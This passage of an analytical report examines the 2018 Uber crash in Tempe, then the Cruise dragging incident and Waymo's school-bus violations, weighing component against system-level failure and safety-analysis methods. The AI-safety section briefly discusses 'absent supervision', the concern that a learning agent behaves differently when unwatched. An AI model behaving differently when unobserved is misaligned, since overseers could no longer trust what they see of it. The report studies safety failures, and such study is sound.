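Two teams applying the same method to the same evidence might identify different causes. Stanton and colleagues say that arguably the most important tests of a method are reliability, meaning consistency between analysts and over time, and validity, meaning success in finding the underlying causes. They found "scant, if any" information about either for most of the eight methods. None of the studies described here reports that a second team repeated its analysis of the Tempe crash.

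AcciMap leaves much to the analyst, who chooses the actors, decides what each contributed and draws the arrows. In *Actor Map and AcciMap*, a separate conference paper on the crash, Stanton and Salmon describe the broader influences on their map as "necessary for the collision to occur". Drawing an arrow cannot establish that an influence was necessary. One would have to ask whether the collision would still have happened if, for example, there had been an international standard, and Uber might well have tested in the same way under a weak or voluntary one.

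Defenders of AcciMap usually answer doubts about its reliability by saying that a method without fixed categories can suit a ferry, a chemical plant or a test car. They also think they can make it more consistent. Researchers have developed lists of standard contributory factors for AcciMaps of lorry crashes and outdoor activities, and Stanton and colleagues wanted similar lists for cars. Stanton (2022), a later report in *Road Collision Investigation Project*, is about developing such taxonomies. Fixed categories should help analysts agree, but they can also lead everyone to overlook the same factor. A list based on ordinary car crashes, for example, would probably not include software that discards a pedestrian's earlier positions.

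Kacianka offers a different defence, that a causal model need not be perfect to be useful, only precise enough for others to review. The flaw in *U* supports this, since anyone can find it by working through four equations. A similar mistake would be much harder to spot in a map with 39 boxes or a framework with 24 overlapping patterns.

How consistent a method needs to be depends on its use. After a single crash, it may help if two teams notice different things, since an engineer can consider both sets of recommendations. But Stanton and colleagues also hope to combine AcciMaps from many collisions to learn which actors and decisions contribute most often, and to direct safety spending accordingly. Disagreement between analysts would then be a serious problem, because regulators could appear in more crashes only because some investigators were more willing to include them. Researchers could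 test consistency directly by giving several teams the NTSB's full set of documents on Tempe, asking them all to use the same method, and comparing their recommendations.

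## Did a machine-learning component fail, or the system that controlled it?

Uber's software mispredicted Elaine Herzberg's path for more than four seconds, and Uber ATG had switched off, weakened or neglected most of the safeguards that could have made the error harmless. People who argue about whether a component or the system controlling it failed in Tempe mostly accept both facts, and they often disagree because they are answering different questions.

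### Three questions in one dispute

Better software would have prevented this crash, and so, probably, would Volvo's automatic emergency braking or a driver who was watching the road. Asking what would have prevented it therefore doesn't settle whether the component or its control failed.

The crash has two correct explanations, which answer different questions. The software's labels, tracking history and predicted paths explain why the car kept going as a woman walked towards its lane. The braking rules, the missing second operator and the unwatched video explain why a software error was enough to kill her, even though the developer expected its software to make errors.

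The next crash will probably start with a different error. Another developer's software might keep its tracking history but misjudge a person in a wheelchair. Uber's repair to its path prediction would not prevent a crash like that, but a second operator or an independent braking system might.

Readers can easily mistake evidence about one of these questions for evidence about another. In Uber ATG's simulation, revised software stopped the car in time. That result is good evidence about what would have saved Herzberg, but much weaker evidence that the next developer most needs better software.

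### The case against the component

A car that had predicted Herzberg's path correctly could have stopped with ordinary braking, even with its driver looking at a phone, nobody in the passenger seat, no safety manager at Uber ATG and no scrutiny from Arizona regulators. The simulations by Uber ATG and Volvo come close to testing this. Each changed the car's technology but not the people or organisations, and the car avoided her in nearly every run. Nobody has run a comparable test of a safety plan or a state permit, and it is hard to see how anyone could.

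Poor oversight also cannot by itself explain why the death happened when it did, because it was present on lap after lap of a loop that Uber's cars had driven about 50,000 times without killing anyone. Jaywalkers were not rare on these routes, so the unlucky event was meeting one while the driver was taking a long look down. Uber ATG could have made that less likely by measuring and reducing the time drivers spent looking down.

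A repaired component also has the advantage that nobody has to keep enforcing it. Software that retains an object's history does so on every trip, whereas a phone ban works only while someone checks on the drivers. Uber ATG repaired its path prediction within nine months of the crash, but it expected its safety management system to take four or five years.

Volvo's factory-fitted automatic emergency braking would probably have helped, which shows how much a good component can do. But it is awkward evidence for the view that a component failed, because the braking system did not fail in Tempe. Uber ATG had decided not to use it, and deciding which safeguards to use is a matter of control.

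Showing that a machine-learning component failed is also harder than showing that some component failed, because the public evidence does not establish which parts of the software Uber ATG had trained on data.

### The case against the control

The ADS reported no fault during the trip, but this shows only that nothing went wrong of the kind Uber ATG had programmed it to detect. The system apparently had no check for a label that kept changing.

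Uber ATG's expectations are better evidence. The NTSB describes ADS development as a process "expected to contain errors and failures", and says the crucial difference from other products is that some of the testing takes place on public roads. In their second week of training, Uber ATG taught its drivers about the system's limitations and prepared them for jaywalkers. A developer that knows a part will sometimes fail, and can name a situation in which people will depend on it, has to plan for a failure in that situation, so if the failure happens, the plan needs more explanation than the part.

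The NTSB similarly found that the danger posed by the software's limitations depended on the safeguards around them. If so, software that is acceptable in one test could be reckless to use in another with weaker safeguards.

A developer can limit a test car's speed without improving either the software or the driver. In Tempe, Uber ATG kept its cars off highways and out of heavy rain and snow but did not restrict testing at night. After the crash, it lowered its top test speed from 45 to 25 mph. A car at 25 mph that recognised a collision only 1.2 seconds ahead, as the ADS did in Tempe, would have about 13 metres left. Without the one-second pause, and with the jerk limit Uber ATG adopted after the crash, it would need about 11 metres to stop. It would therefore stop in time even though the software still predicted the collision late.

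The argument for blaming the control system can go too far if a developer uses the inevitability of errors to excuse careless work on the software. Ryan and colleagues cite research on this excuse in machine learning. They answer that reducing bugs is standard practice in safety-critical engineering, and that a developer should document this work in a safety assurance case, a written justification that a system is acceptably safe for a defined use. By that standard, Uber ATG could say in its defense that it expected errors only if it had worked to reduce them and knew roughly how many remained. The NTSB does not give the software's error rate, so it is hard to judge how good the component was for its stage of development.

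### A bad part, a bad interface or a missing requirement?

Whenever the software changed its label for Herzberg, it stopped using her earlier positions and briefly treated her as motionless. This discarding of her tracking history is the best test of the two readings, because it can look like any of three kinds of flaw.

The classifier gave wrong labels and the predictor gave wrong paths, so an engineer might blame both components and want them improved. But the designers intended the predictor to discard an object's past positions when its label changed, and it did. The NTSB does not record why they chose this. One possible reason is that a changed label sometimes means the software has confused two objects, so the old positions may belong to something else.

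A second engineer might blame a bad interface between the classifier and the predictor. It is reasonable for a classifier to revise its label as a car gets closer, and for a predictor to start afresh with a new object. The problem came from combining them, as it did with the legs and landing software of the Mars Polar Lander.

Accuracy scores could easily fail to reveal a flaw like this. Suppose software labels an object ten times a second for four seconds, and two classifiers each get 36 of the 40 labels right. The first makes its four mistakes in a row, so the label changes twice, once at each end of the run. The second makes them at scattered moments, so the label changes eight times. Both classifiers score 90 percent, but the second causes the system to erase the object's history four times as often.

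The third possibility is that nobody had required the software to predict the motion of every object it detected moving, however it classified the object. That omission would account for the problem with changing labels and for two flaws unrelated to them. The software treated "other" objects as stationary, and it assumed that a bicycle follows its lane.

The diagnosis determines what the developer tests and what it repairs:

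| Diagnosis | Test that would reveal the flaw | Repair | What the repair could leave in place |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bad part | Score the classifier and the predictor separately | Train a better classifier or correct the predictor | Errors that arise only when the two work together |
| Bad interface | Give the predictor accurate positions with labels that keep changing | Keep the history, or make the label steadier | Wrong predictions for objects whose label does not change |
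| Missing requirement | Compare every moving object's predicted path with where it went | Require a prediction based on motion, and look for other rules that conflict with it | Hazards for which nobody has written a requirement |

Two repairs in the same row can have different effects. If the software waited for several matching readings before changing a label, it would preserve more history but take longer to correct a wrong label. Uber ATG's repair was to keep the history through every label change, which avoids that delay.

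The interface diagnosis describes well how the reset happened, but the missing requirement explains more of what went wrong. We can only infer that the requirement was missing, because Uber ATG's requirements are not public. The company may have had such a requirement and failed to test the system against it.

Some requirements for learned software are hard to write. Ryan and colleagues give the example of recognising road signs "in typical weather and light conditions", which doesn't tell a tester what counts as typical. Nobody could completely define how a pedestrian appears in lidar data, either. But an engineer can write a one-sentence rule that the software should predict a walking object will keep walking, and check it against recorded trips.

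Driving more laps would have been a poor way to find the flaw, because most people who start to cross a road stop for an approaching car or get across before it arrives. The software could have misjudged many of them without a collision. In comments to the US Department of Transportation in December 2018, the NTSB wrote that developers' road tests of new technology "cannot serve to demonstrate safety". But road tests can supply recordings for a better test, in which engineers look for wrong predictions that did no harm.

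The flaw was in the software, but a developer that checked only whether each part was accurate might have missed it. This somewhat supports the view that the system failed rather than a single component, even leaving aside the driver and the regulators.

### Had anyone named these hazards before the crash?

The best way to check whether the safety constraints were chosen in hindsight would be to compare the crash in Tempe with the hazards listed in an analysis of a similar car, finished before March 2018. Uber ATG's own analysis would be the most useful, but the NTSB's final report does not reproduce one, and the agency judged the company's risk-assessment procedures inadequate. Documents written for other purposes still give some idea of what people knew before the crash.

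| Hazard | Named before March 2018? | By whom |
|---|---|---|
| A person stops watching automation that seldom fails | Yes, in detail | Researchers, from at least 1982; the NTSB, in its 2017 report on the Williston crash |
| A pedestrian crosses away from a crosswalk | Yes, in detail | Uber ATG, in its driver training |
| The software does not detect, or respond properly to, something on the road | Yes, in general terms | NHTSA, in its 2017 guidance |
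| Layers of protection wear away without anyone noticing | Yes, in general terms | Rasmussen, in 1997 |
| The ADS withholds braking and does not alert the driver | Partly | Uber ATG knew about the delay and relied on the driver; the NTSB mentions no earlier warning about the missing alert |
| A change of label erases an object's motion | Not as far as the NTSB reports | |

Uber ATG could therefore have foreseen that its drivers might stop watching and that pedestrians might cross anywhere. The Williston report, published about six months before the Tempe crash, was especially relevant. The NTSB addressed its advice on driver monitoring to six carmakers, and Uber ATG was not one of them. The carmakers' automation was less ambitious than Uber ATG's, but it depended on a human monitor in the same way.

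NHTSA's guidance is weaker evidence. Its 12 areas included "object and event detection and response" and the system's fallback when something goes wrong, but headings that broad cover almost any crash, and an engineer could not work out from them what to change.

The engineers who wrote the rule about changed labels could have found the more specific flaw with STPA, a systematic method that Leveson had published by 2011. An analyst using STPA would start with the control action "brake" and ask how the ADS might fail to give it when necessary. One answer is that the software wrongly predicts that a person will stay out of the lane. That prediction depends on the object's earlier positions, so the analyst would next ask when those might be unavailable, which leads to the rule.

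But this path is much easier to trace when one knows where it ends. An analyst in 2017 would have faced many control actions, each with many possible causes, and might have stopped before reaching this one. Because some flaws will escape any analysis, a test car needs safeguards that work even when nobody has identified the flaw. Volvo's AEB could have braked for Herzberg without anyone at Uber ATG knowing about the tracking-history flaw.

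### Other objections to the systems reading

Critics can also complain that the systems reading is too easy to apply. Someone applying it can describe a burst tyre as inadequate control of maintenance, and a flaw in the rubber as inadequate control of the supplier. If every fault counts as a control flaw, we learn nothing by calling a crash a control failure.

The objection is right that the label "inadequate control" is uninformative by itself, since STAMP applies it even to a broken part. The explanation becomes informative when it names a controller who had the authority to act, could have obtained the necessary information and had time to use it, because that claim could be false.

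The evidence from Tempe points to a failure of control. Managers had cameras that could have shown them distracted drivers, months in which to look, and the power to put a second person back in each car. Investigators inspected the brakes, lights, suspension and tyres and found no defect that could have affected how the car drove. Uber ATG had fitted four new tyres three days before the crash and recalibrated the ADS's sensors five days before. There would have been little evidence of a control failure if a new brake line had burst because of a flaw that no inspection could detect, with two attentive operators in the car and Volvo's AEB switched on.

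A more practical worry is that wide explanations dilute responsibility. When an investigator names the driver, the engineers, the managers, the state and the federal government, each can blame the others. Philosophers call this the "problem of many hands", a term that Ryan and colleagues trace to Thompson. So many people contribute to what a large organisation does that it may be difficult, even in principle, to tell who is responsible for the result.

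However, responsibility does not have to shrink as more people share it. In *Risk Alignment in Agentic AI Systems*, Clatterbuck, Castro and Muñoz Morán (2024) borrow an example from the philosopher Sven Nyholm in which an adult and a child rob a bank. The child carries the gun and does most of the work, while the adult supervises and would step in if necessary. The adult still bears most or all of the responsibility. In Tempe, the ADS did most of the driving while the safety driver and Uber ATG supervised it. The driver's failure to watch does not reduce the company's duty to other people on the road.

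This answers the moral worry better than the legal one. Prosecutors need to identify a specific duty and the person or company that broke it, and a long list of contributors may make that harder. But investigators can help by recording who was responsible for each safeguard. Thompson also proposes giving conflicting responsibilities to different bodies. This would have applied directly to Uber ATG, whose head of operations was in charge of the testing programme and was also the safety manager. A narrow view of the cause did not produce a clearly fairer result in Tempe, where the only person a court punished was the safety driver in the car.

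The strongest practical objection is that improving a component is sometimes the cheapest form of control. Retaining an object's history sounds like a modest change to the software, although the NTSB does not say what it cost. Putting a second person in each of 40 cars costs money on every shift, and people are poor monitors. A developer who distrusts component fixes might spend a lot on supervision and leave an obvious bug in place.

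Fixing the bug is consistent with STAMP, and it is often the right first step when an error is frequent and well understood. Drivers routinely met jaywalkers, so designing the software to handle them was probably more useful than any refinement of the phone policy. A backup is valuable because it can catch errors nobody has found yet, especially when it does not share the main system's weaknesses. Volvo's AEB had its own sensors and software, so it would not have been affected by the rule that made Uber's program discard Herzberg's earlier positions. A developer can compare spending on fixes with spending on backups only if it knows how often its software makes dangerous errors and how many of them the backups catch, so controlling the component includes measuring both.

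### How AI-safety writers use the case

The argument about components has a parallel in AI safety research. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (2016), by Dario Amodei and colleagues, set out five technical problems and related the risk of accidents to standard machine-learning methods. They defined an accident as a case in which a designer has a task in mind but the resulting system produces "harmful and unexpected results". They proposed sorting safety problems by where in the technical process something goes wrong.

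Raji and Dobbe (2024), in *Concrete Problems in AI Safety, Revisited*, matched three of the five problems to real cases. They used Tempe and the 2016 Tesla crash at Williston to illustrate "safe exploration", the problem of avoiding harm while an algorithm is learning. Journalists had concentrated on what the software failed to recognise. Raji and Dobbe argue that the missing safety measures matter more, because the companies were in effect testing unfinished products on the public and the systems "were *expected* to fail". This is close to the NTSB's reasoning. An error that the developer expected is hard to call an unexpected result, so Tempe fits the earlier definition of an accident badly.

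The crash only loosely fits the problem of safe exploration. In machine learning, exploration usually means trying actions to learn their effects, and the NTSB does not describe the Uber car as doing this. The car was following a planned route while its developer collected data, and the danger came from testing it among people who had not agreed to take part. Another of the five problems, how a system behaves on inputs unlike its training data, may fit the changing labels better, but nobody outside Uber ATG knows what that data contained.

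Raji and Dobbe also compare the crash to "absent supervision", a term from a 2017 set of test problems for learning agents by Leike and colleagues. It refers to the concern that an agent may behave differently when its supervisor is away. The ADS had nearly the opposite defect, because it behaved the same whether or not the driver was watching. It should have slowed down or warned her if she looked away. Raji and Dobbe point out that Uber ATG had a form of oversight, because managers could review the video. Such reviews could have changed drivers' habits over time, but they could not have made up for an inattentive driver that night.

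Raji and Dobbe conclude that a primary cause of both crashes was people's poor engagement with the safety features, not the technical function of those features. They leave out the ADS's braking delay and the decision to switch off Volvo's system. Including these would have strengthened their wider argument that AI-safety research neglects practical engineering work such as specification, integration and validation. The tracking history is a good example of an integration problem. But the cases cannot show how common such problems are, because Raji and Dobbe chose each one to fit a category.

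Dobbe developed the systems view further in *System Safety and Artificial Intelligence* (2022), which introduces Leveson's work to people concerned with AI. He draws seven lessons from her book and argues that neither AI research nor policy proposals have incorporated them. The central idea is that safety is a property of the whole system. Tempe gives this some support, since the danger of Uber's software depended on the car's speed, its brakes and its driver. Dobbe took the same approach in *AI Safety is Stuck in Technical Terms* (2025), a response to the International AI Safety Report.

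Other accounts mention the crash more briefly. In *The State of AI Ethics Report (January 2021)* (2021), Abhishek Gupta summarises a Wired article about why prosecutors did not charge Uber, and argues that several parties should share liability. *Criminal Liability in AI-Enabled Autonomous Vehicles* (2025), a comparative legal study, uses Tempe as one of its cases. The table compares one claim from each of four accounts with the record.

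| Account | Claim | What the NTSB reported |
|---|---|---|
| Raji and Dobbe | The official cause was Uber ATG's inadequate safety culture | The probable cause was the driver's failure to monitor; the safety culture lay behind the contributing factors |
| Clatterbuck and colleagues | The NTSB found that the disabled braking system would likely have prevented the crash | A standard XC90 "might have prevented or at least mitigated" it |
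| *The State of AI Ethics Report (January 2021)* | The NTSB found many parties at fault, and the software's errors were the major culprit | The NTSB does not assign fault, and its probable cause does not mention the software's errors |
| *Criminal Liability in AI-Enabled Autonomous Vehicles* | Uber disabled the ADS's emergency braking to limit clashes with human intervention | Uber ATG restricted the ADS's braking because of false alarms |

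The first three mistakes all make the company or its technology look more responsible than the NTSB's formal verdict did. None of them ruins the argument it appears in, because the NTSB's detailed findings support a broad view of the crash. But a reader who relied on Raji and Dobbe would not learn that the formal verdict put one employee's conduct first, which would have been a useful fact in a paper about how people explain AI failures.

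The mistake in the legal study matters more because of the study's subject. Uber ATG limited automatic braking to make up for its software's false alarms. A court might view that quite differently from limiting it to avoid interfering with a human driver, which seems to give priority to human control.

Clatterbuck and colleagues discuss the case in the most detail, drawing heavily on Lauren Smiley's article. They examine how developers and users should share responsibility for the actions of AI agents, programs that carry out tasks for a user with little supervision. They report that Vasquez said she had been told to monitor a work Slack channel continuously, while Uber said she was to do so only when she was not driving. She also believed that an automatic braking system was on, but Uber had disabled it.

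If she believed this, the NTSB may have been too quick to rule out her knowledge of the system as a factor. It found that she understood how the ADS worked, but she could have understood that without knowing that Volvo's separate system was off. After the crash, Uber ATG's new training covered the limitations of both systems, whereas the NTSB's description of the old training mentions only the ADS. This is some evidence for her account, but a driver facing prison had an obvious reason to say that she had counted on a backup. The belief would also not excuse streaming a television programme.

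Clatterbuck and colleagues doubt that Vasquez could realistically have stopped the car, citing the darkness, Herzberg's dark clothes and the late alert. The street lighting and the NTSB's estimate of an attentive driver's response time are evidence against this. They argue more convincingly that Uber should have anticipated complacency even if its driver could not.

They recommend that an AI agent periodically check that its user is still paying attention, and that it give people a reasonable amount of time to step in when it needs them to. They also warn developers against trying to avoid liability by asking users to approve an agent's plan at the last second, because approval means little if the user has had no time to understand the plan. The ADS gave its driver only one alert, 0.2 seconds before impact, which was too little time to step in.

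## Does the lesson hold for cars without a safety driver?

Much of what went wrong in Tempe involved the safety driver and how much Uber ATG relied on her. Robotaxis carry passengers with nobody at the wheel, so they have no safety driver to become complacent. Two later cases help show which parts of the Tempe analysis depended on the safety driver. One is a 2023 crash in San Francisco involving Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors (GM). In the other, cars run by Waymo, Alphabet's self-driving company, repeatedly passed stopped school buses in 2025 and 2026.

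### How Cruise's car lost track of a pedestrian

On the night of 2 October 2023, a Cruise car with nobody in it was waiting at a red light beside a Nissan with a human driver. After the light turned green, a woman began to cross on the far side of the junction, against her signal. She walked through the Cruise car's lane and stopped in the Nissan's, where oncoming traffic blocked her way. The Nissan hit her and threw her into the path of the Cruise car, which ran over her, stopped, and then dragged her about 20 feet while pulling over. She was seriously injured.

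Cruise commissioned a report on its conduct from the law firm Quinn Emanuel and a technical report from the engineering consultancy Exponent. *Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash* (Koopman, 2024) combines their timelines. Koopman advises readers to assume that both reports present Cruise as favorably as possible. Exponent's report is also heavily redacted in places.

| Seconds from the Cruise car's impact | Event |
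|---|---|
| −7.7 | The software predicts that the pedestrian will cross the car's lane; the car keeps accelerating |
| −4.8 | The predicted paths of the Nissan and the pedestrian could meet, but the software does not consider a collision between them |
| −2.9 | The Nissan hits her at 21.7 mph |
| −2.0 | The software stops tracking her continuously |
| −0.78 | She enters the car's lane, 21.5 feet ahead |
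| −0.25 | The ADS commands braking and steering, at 19.1 mph |
| 0 | The car hits her at 18.6 mph; the software diagnoses a side impact |
| 1.78 | The car stops |
| 1.83 | The car starts to pull over, dragging her |
| 8.8 | The car stops for good |

The car sped up from about 5.5 to 13.5 mph while the pedestrian was crossing its lane, because a machine-learning model predicted that she would be out of the lane before the car reached her. The prediction was right, but Koopman argues the car should have slowed anyway. California law requires drivers to slow for a pedestrian in a crosswalk, and the extra speed left less time to react to a surprise.

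As in Tempe, the software lost information about a pedestrian it had already detected. But unlike Uber's car, Cruise's braked for any occupied space directly ahead, even when it could not classify what it saw, on the assumption that a person might be there. This protection triggered braking too late. Exponent found that the car would have avoided the pedestrian if it had braked when she entered the lane, but the ADS commanded braking about half a second after that.

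The worst error came after the car stopped, when it moved again to pull over. The manoeuvre was meant to reach a "minimal risk condition", the industry's term for a stable stop that reduces the risk of a crash. Pulling over makes sense after a minor side impact, but the software had misdiagnosed the collision, and an error in its map also contributed to the decision to move. A side camera showed the woman's feet and lower legs throughout, but the software only briefly detected her legs and never classified them. The car stopped early because a wheel was slipping against her body. Otherwise it might have dragged her for up to 100 feet.

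Exponent found no hardware or software failure, so this is another accident in which the parts may have worked as designed. Some Cruise staff thought it unreasonable to expect the software to track a pedestrian through such a collision, and one called the scenario an "insane hypothetical". A Nissan throwing a pedestrian across a lane was certainly unusual, but nobody needed to foresee it to write the rule Koopman recommends. Under that rule, a car should not move after a collision until it has established where everyone nearby is, including under the car.

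### What a person in the car could have done

Koopman thinks Cruise removed its safety drivers too early. A driver could not have responded in the 0.78 seconds after the woman entered the lane, but could have responded to the Nissan hitting her about two seconds earlier. A driver who braked fully within about 2.4 seconds of the Nissan's impact would have stopped in time, by this reference's rough calculation, which assumes the grip that police measured in Tempe. The corresponding limit in Tempe was 2.6 seconds, so an attentive driver in the Cruise car would have had a similar chance to one in Tempe.

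The dragging would have been easier to prevent. In Tempe, Vasquez looked up very late but still pressed the brake 0.7 seconds after impact. Cruise's car did not start to pull over until 1.83 seconds after impact. By then, even a driver as inattentive as Vasquez would probably have stopped the car and kept it stopped, if braking overrode the ADS as it did in Uber's cars. A car without a safety driver avoids complacency at the wheel, but it also lacks someone who would usually notice that it had just run a person over.

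### The remote staff and the regulators

Cruise relied on contractors in Arizona to assist its cars remotely. They connected within five seconds of the impact, over a slightly delayed video link, but the ADS was already pulling the car over without waiting for their advice. Koopman suspects that the designers were reacting to public criticism of stranded robotaxis blocking traffic. If so, their reason for the unsafe rule was respectable, much like Uber ATG's worry about false alarms.

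Koopman also concludes that the remote staff seemed to know about the dragging almost immediately. They had seen the pedestrian on the bonnet, heard bumps and seen the car pulling over. Fortune (2024) reported more cautiously that the internal investigation could not establish exactly what they saw. Fortune's version seems safer, because the staff could have heard bumps without knowing that someone was trapped underneath. They described the collision as minor, and Cruise's crisis team received its first unambiguous message about the dragging at 3:45 the next morning, more than six hours later. A bystander called the emergency services, and there is no sign that Cruise or its contractors did.

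Some regulators then did not get this information. By the time Cruise met them on 3 October, more than 100 of its employees, including the chief executive, knew about the dragging. ITS International's *Cruise says it 'fell woefully short' in aftermath of October 2023 collision* reports Quinn Emanuel's finding that Cruise played or tried to play the full video in its meetings but did not describe the dragging aloud, even though connection problems kept some officials from seeing it. Cruise also left the dragging out of its first two written reports to NHTSA. California's Department of Motor Vehicles suspended Cruise's driverless permits on 24 October.

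Quinn Emanuel did not find evidence that Cruise intended to mislead regulators. City officials saw the full video on 3 October and discussed the dragging with the company, which is evidence against a plan to hide it from everyone. But Smith (2024) points out that Quinn Emanuel's clients included GM as well as Cruise, and that its report does not cover GM's internal discussions.

Cruise had to report its crash to NHTSA, but it left the most important fact out of its reports. A reporting requirement would therefore have closed only part of the regulatory gap in Tempe. Regulators also need the original video and time to watch it.

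### Waymo and the school buses

Texas law requires drivers to stop and stay stopped for a school bus showing stop signals, such as flashing red lights or an extended stop arm. NHTSA opened an investigation in October 2025 after a news report of a Waymo car passing a school bus in Atlanta. On 10 December, Waymo filed a recall covering 3,067 vehicles.

Waymo's explanation, in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), is that two features conflicted. The ADS already had a feature to keep it from obstructing "priority vehicles", including school buses. A software release that reached most of the fleet in mid-September changed how the ADS predicted what other road users intended to do. After that, when a Waymo car had stopped for a school bus, the ADS sometimes classified the car as being in the bus's way and drove on to clear the road.

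This closely resembles the problem with Uber's tracking history, since both arose from how one part of the software used another's output. It also shows that a software fix may not last, because the next release can change something the fix depends on.

Waymo found the problem faster than Uber ATG found its inattentive drivers. Waymo's monitoring detected the first known case on 22 September, without a police citation, and by 17 November the company had installed a fix in every affected car. It knew of 12 citations related to the behaviour and no collisions.

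### Why the software fix was not enough

Waymo's cars kept passing school buses illegally. Austin ISD's letter of 20 November, *Continuing Violations of Texas Transportation Code § 545.066* (2025), counted 19 cases since the school year began, about 1.5 a week. Five came after Waymo had assured the school district on 5 November that updates were in place. Some of those five cars may still have been running the old software, because the rollout took another 12 days, but that cannot explain the later cases. School Transportation News' *Waymo Driverless Vehicles Continue to Illegally Pass School Buses* put the total at 24 by mid-January. That was five more in about eight weeks, a slower rate than before, though school holidays probably account for part of the drop.

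The best-documented later case happened in Austin on 12 January 2026. According to NTSB's preliminary report, *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026), a Waymo car stopped correctly for a bus that was loading students. Its automated driving system then sent remote assistance the prompt "is this a school bus with active signals?" An agent in Michigan replied "No", and the car drove past while the bus's stop arms were still out.

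In Tempe, the ADS's changing labels did not trigger a request for help. In Austin, the ADS stopped when it was uncertain and sent a question to a person, who gave the wrong answer. The November fix stopped the software from prioritizing clearing the road over staying stopped. Nothing in Waymo's description suggests that the fix would have corrected a person's wrong answer.

It would be premature to blame the agent, for the same reasons that blaming only Vasquez was too simple. The NTSB has not yet determined a probable cause, and its preliminary report does not describe what the agent could see, how long the agent had to answer, or how often such prompts came. Four other vehicles had also driven past the bus before the agent replied, which might have suggested that the bus's signals were off.

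A mistaken "no" is more dangerous than a mistaken "yes" because it can send a car past children in the road, while a mistaken "yes" delays traffic. Waymo could require a second person to confirm any "no", or keep the car stopped while its sensors still detect a school bus's stop arm.

Waiting can also cause problems, as it did during a power cut in San Francisco in December 2025. Waymo told California's utilities regulator that its cars sometimes wait for remote staff to confirm that they can cross a junction with dead traffic lights. The blackout produced so many requests that replies slowed, and cars blocked the road. Unlike an inattentive safety driver, who affects one car, an overloaded remote team can affect a large part of a fleet at once.

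NHTSA seems to have anticipated that the problem might extend beyond the car. Its *Information Request ID PE25013-1* (2025), sent a week before the recall, defined the system under investigation to include equipment "on or off the vehicle". The agency asked Waymo to describe the role of remote assistance and how it changes the remote staff's interface.

On 9 November 2026, NHTSA opened a further inquiry, into whether the recall had worked. The Straits Times' *US opens probe into Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations* (2026) reported that it covers 2,895 vehicles and that, according to NHTSA, most of the incidents happened after November 2025. In the Austin district's count up to mid-January, 19 of the 24 incidents had happened by 20 November, so NHTSA must be counting later incidents or ones from elsewhere. Waymo responded that it had made significant improvements and had received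 no citations since March. The lack of citations is encouraging but weak evidence, since a car can pass a bus without anyone issuing a citation, and schools close for much of the summer.

The software fix was therefore not enough, although it may well have corrected the defect that Waymo identified. *Schools Flag Safety Incidents As Driverless Cars Enter More Cities* (Blad, 2026) reported that Atlanta's schools had counted nine passings since May 2025. If any of these happened before the faulty release in August, the defect described in the recall cannot have caused them. Waymo also met the Austin district in December to review data on buses' light patterns, which suggests that recognising the signals was a separate problem. A car can pass a bus because its software calculates that the car is in the way, because it fails to detect the lights or because it receives bad advice, and fixing one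 of these problems does not fix the others.

### Limiting service until the software works

The Austin district had asked Waymo to stop driving for about four hours each morning and afternoon on school days. Waymo refused, but it did restrict driving in response to two other defects in 2026. When its cars were at risk of driving into floodwater, it tightened its weather restrictions while it developed a permanent remedy (NHTSA, 2026). It also restricted freeway driving after finding that cars might enter closed construction zones. Such restrictions work even before anyone understands every cause of an error, and the school-bus case seemed to need a measure of this kind.

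Waymo's best argument against a pause is that human drivers also pass school buses illegally. Its chief safety officer told CBS News that the company outperformed human drivers, and mentioned more than 10,000 human violations a year in Austin (*NTSB opens investigation into Waymo robotaxis for improperly passing school buses*). Six vehicles passed the bus on 12 January, and five of them were not Waymo's. A pause might not make children safer if Waymo's passengers switched to ordinary cars.

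Judging this would require knowing how often each kind of driver passes a stopped school bus per encounter. Waymo has said its cars meet thousands of school buses a week across the country, but that figure is not specific to Austin, and the human total does not include the number of encounters. NHTSA asked Waymo how many stopped school buses each car had encountered, which would supply Waymo's half of the comparison.

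### The cases beside Tempe

The table treats the school-bus defect and the incident of 12 January separately, because different safeguards failed.

| Case | What the ADS got wrong | Assumed safeguard | Missing feedback | What changed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tempe, 2018 | Predicted that a woman crossing the road would stay out of the car's lane | An attentive safety driver | Whether the driver was watching; that the ADS was withholding braking | Path prediction, braking rules, driver monitoring, a second operator |
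| San Francisco, 2023 | Lost track of a pedestrian and diagnosed a side impact | Pulling over after a collision, with remote help | Where the pedestrian was; what remote staff had seen | Permits suspended, 950 vehicles recalled, chief executive resigned |
| School buses, autumn 2025 | Concluded that it was obstructing the bus | The car's rules for stopping at school buses | Not established | Software fix for the whole fleet |
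| Austin, January 2026 | Could not settle whether the bus's signals were active | A remote agent's answer | Not established | Unspecified improvements; investigations continue |

In Tempe and San Francisco, the design depended on a backup that learned of the danger too late to act. In Austin, the backup was asked in time but gave the wrong answer. Moving the human elsewhere did not remove the need to check what that person could see and how reliably they responded.

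The comparison is weakest on how much error to tolerate. Uber ATG was testing unfinished software, whereas Cruise and Waymo were running public services and had removed the driver because they judged that the software no longer needed one. A faulty component counts more heavily against Cruise and Waymo because fewer safeguards remain to catch its errors.

The harm also differs. Nobody was hurt in the school-bus incidents that Waymo or the NTSB has described, and Waymo maintains that its cars could still detect and avoid people as they passed a bus. A crash in Santa Monica in January 2026 provides some evidence for this claim. A child ran out from behind a parked SUV near a school, and a Waymo car hit her, causing minor injuries. Waymo says the car braked from about 17 mph to under 6 mph before contact, and estimates from its own model that an attentive human driver would have hit her at about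 14 mph. NHTSA is investigating the crash, including whether the car should have been driving more slowly near a school at drop-off time.
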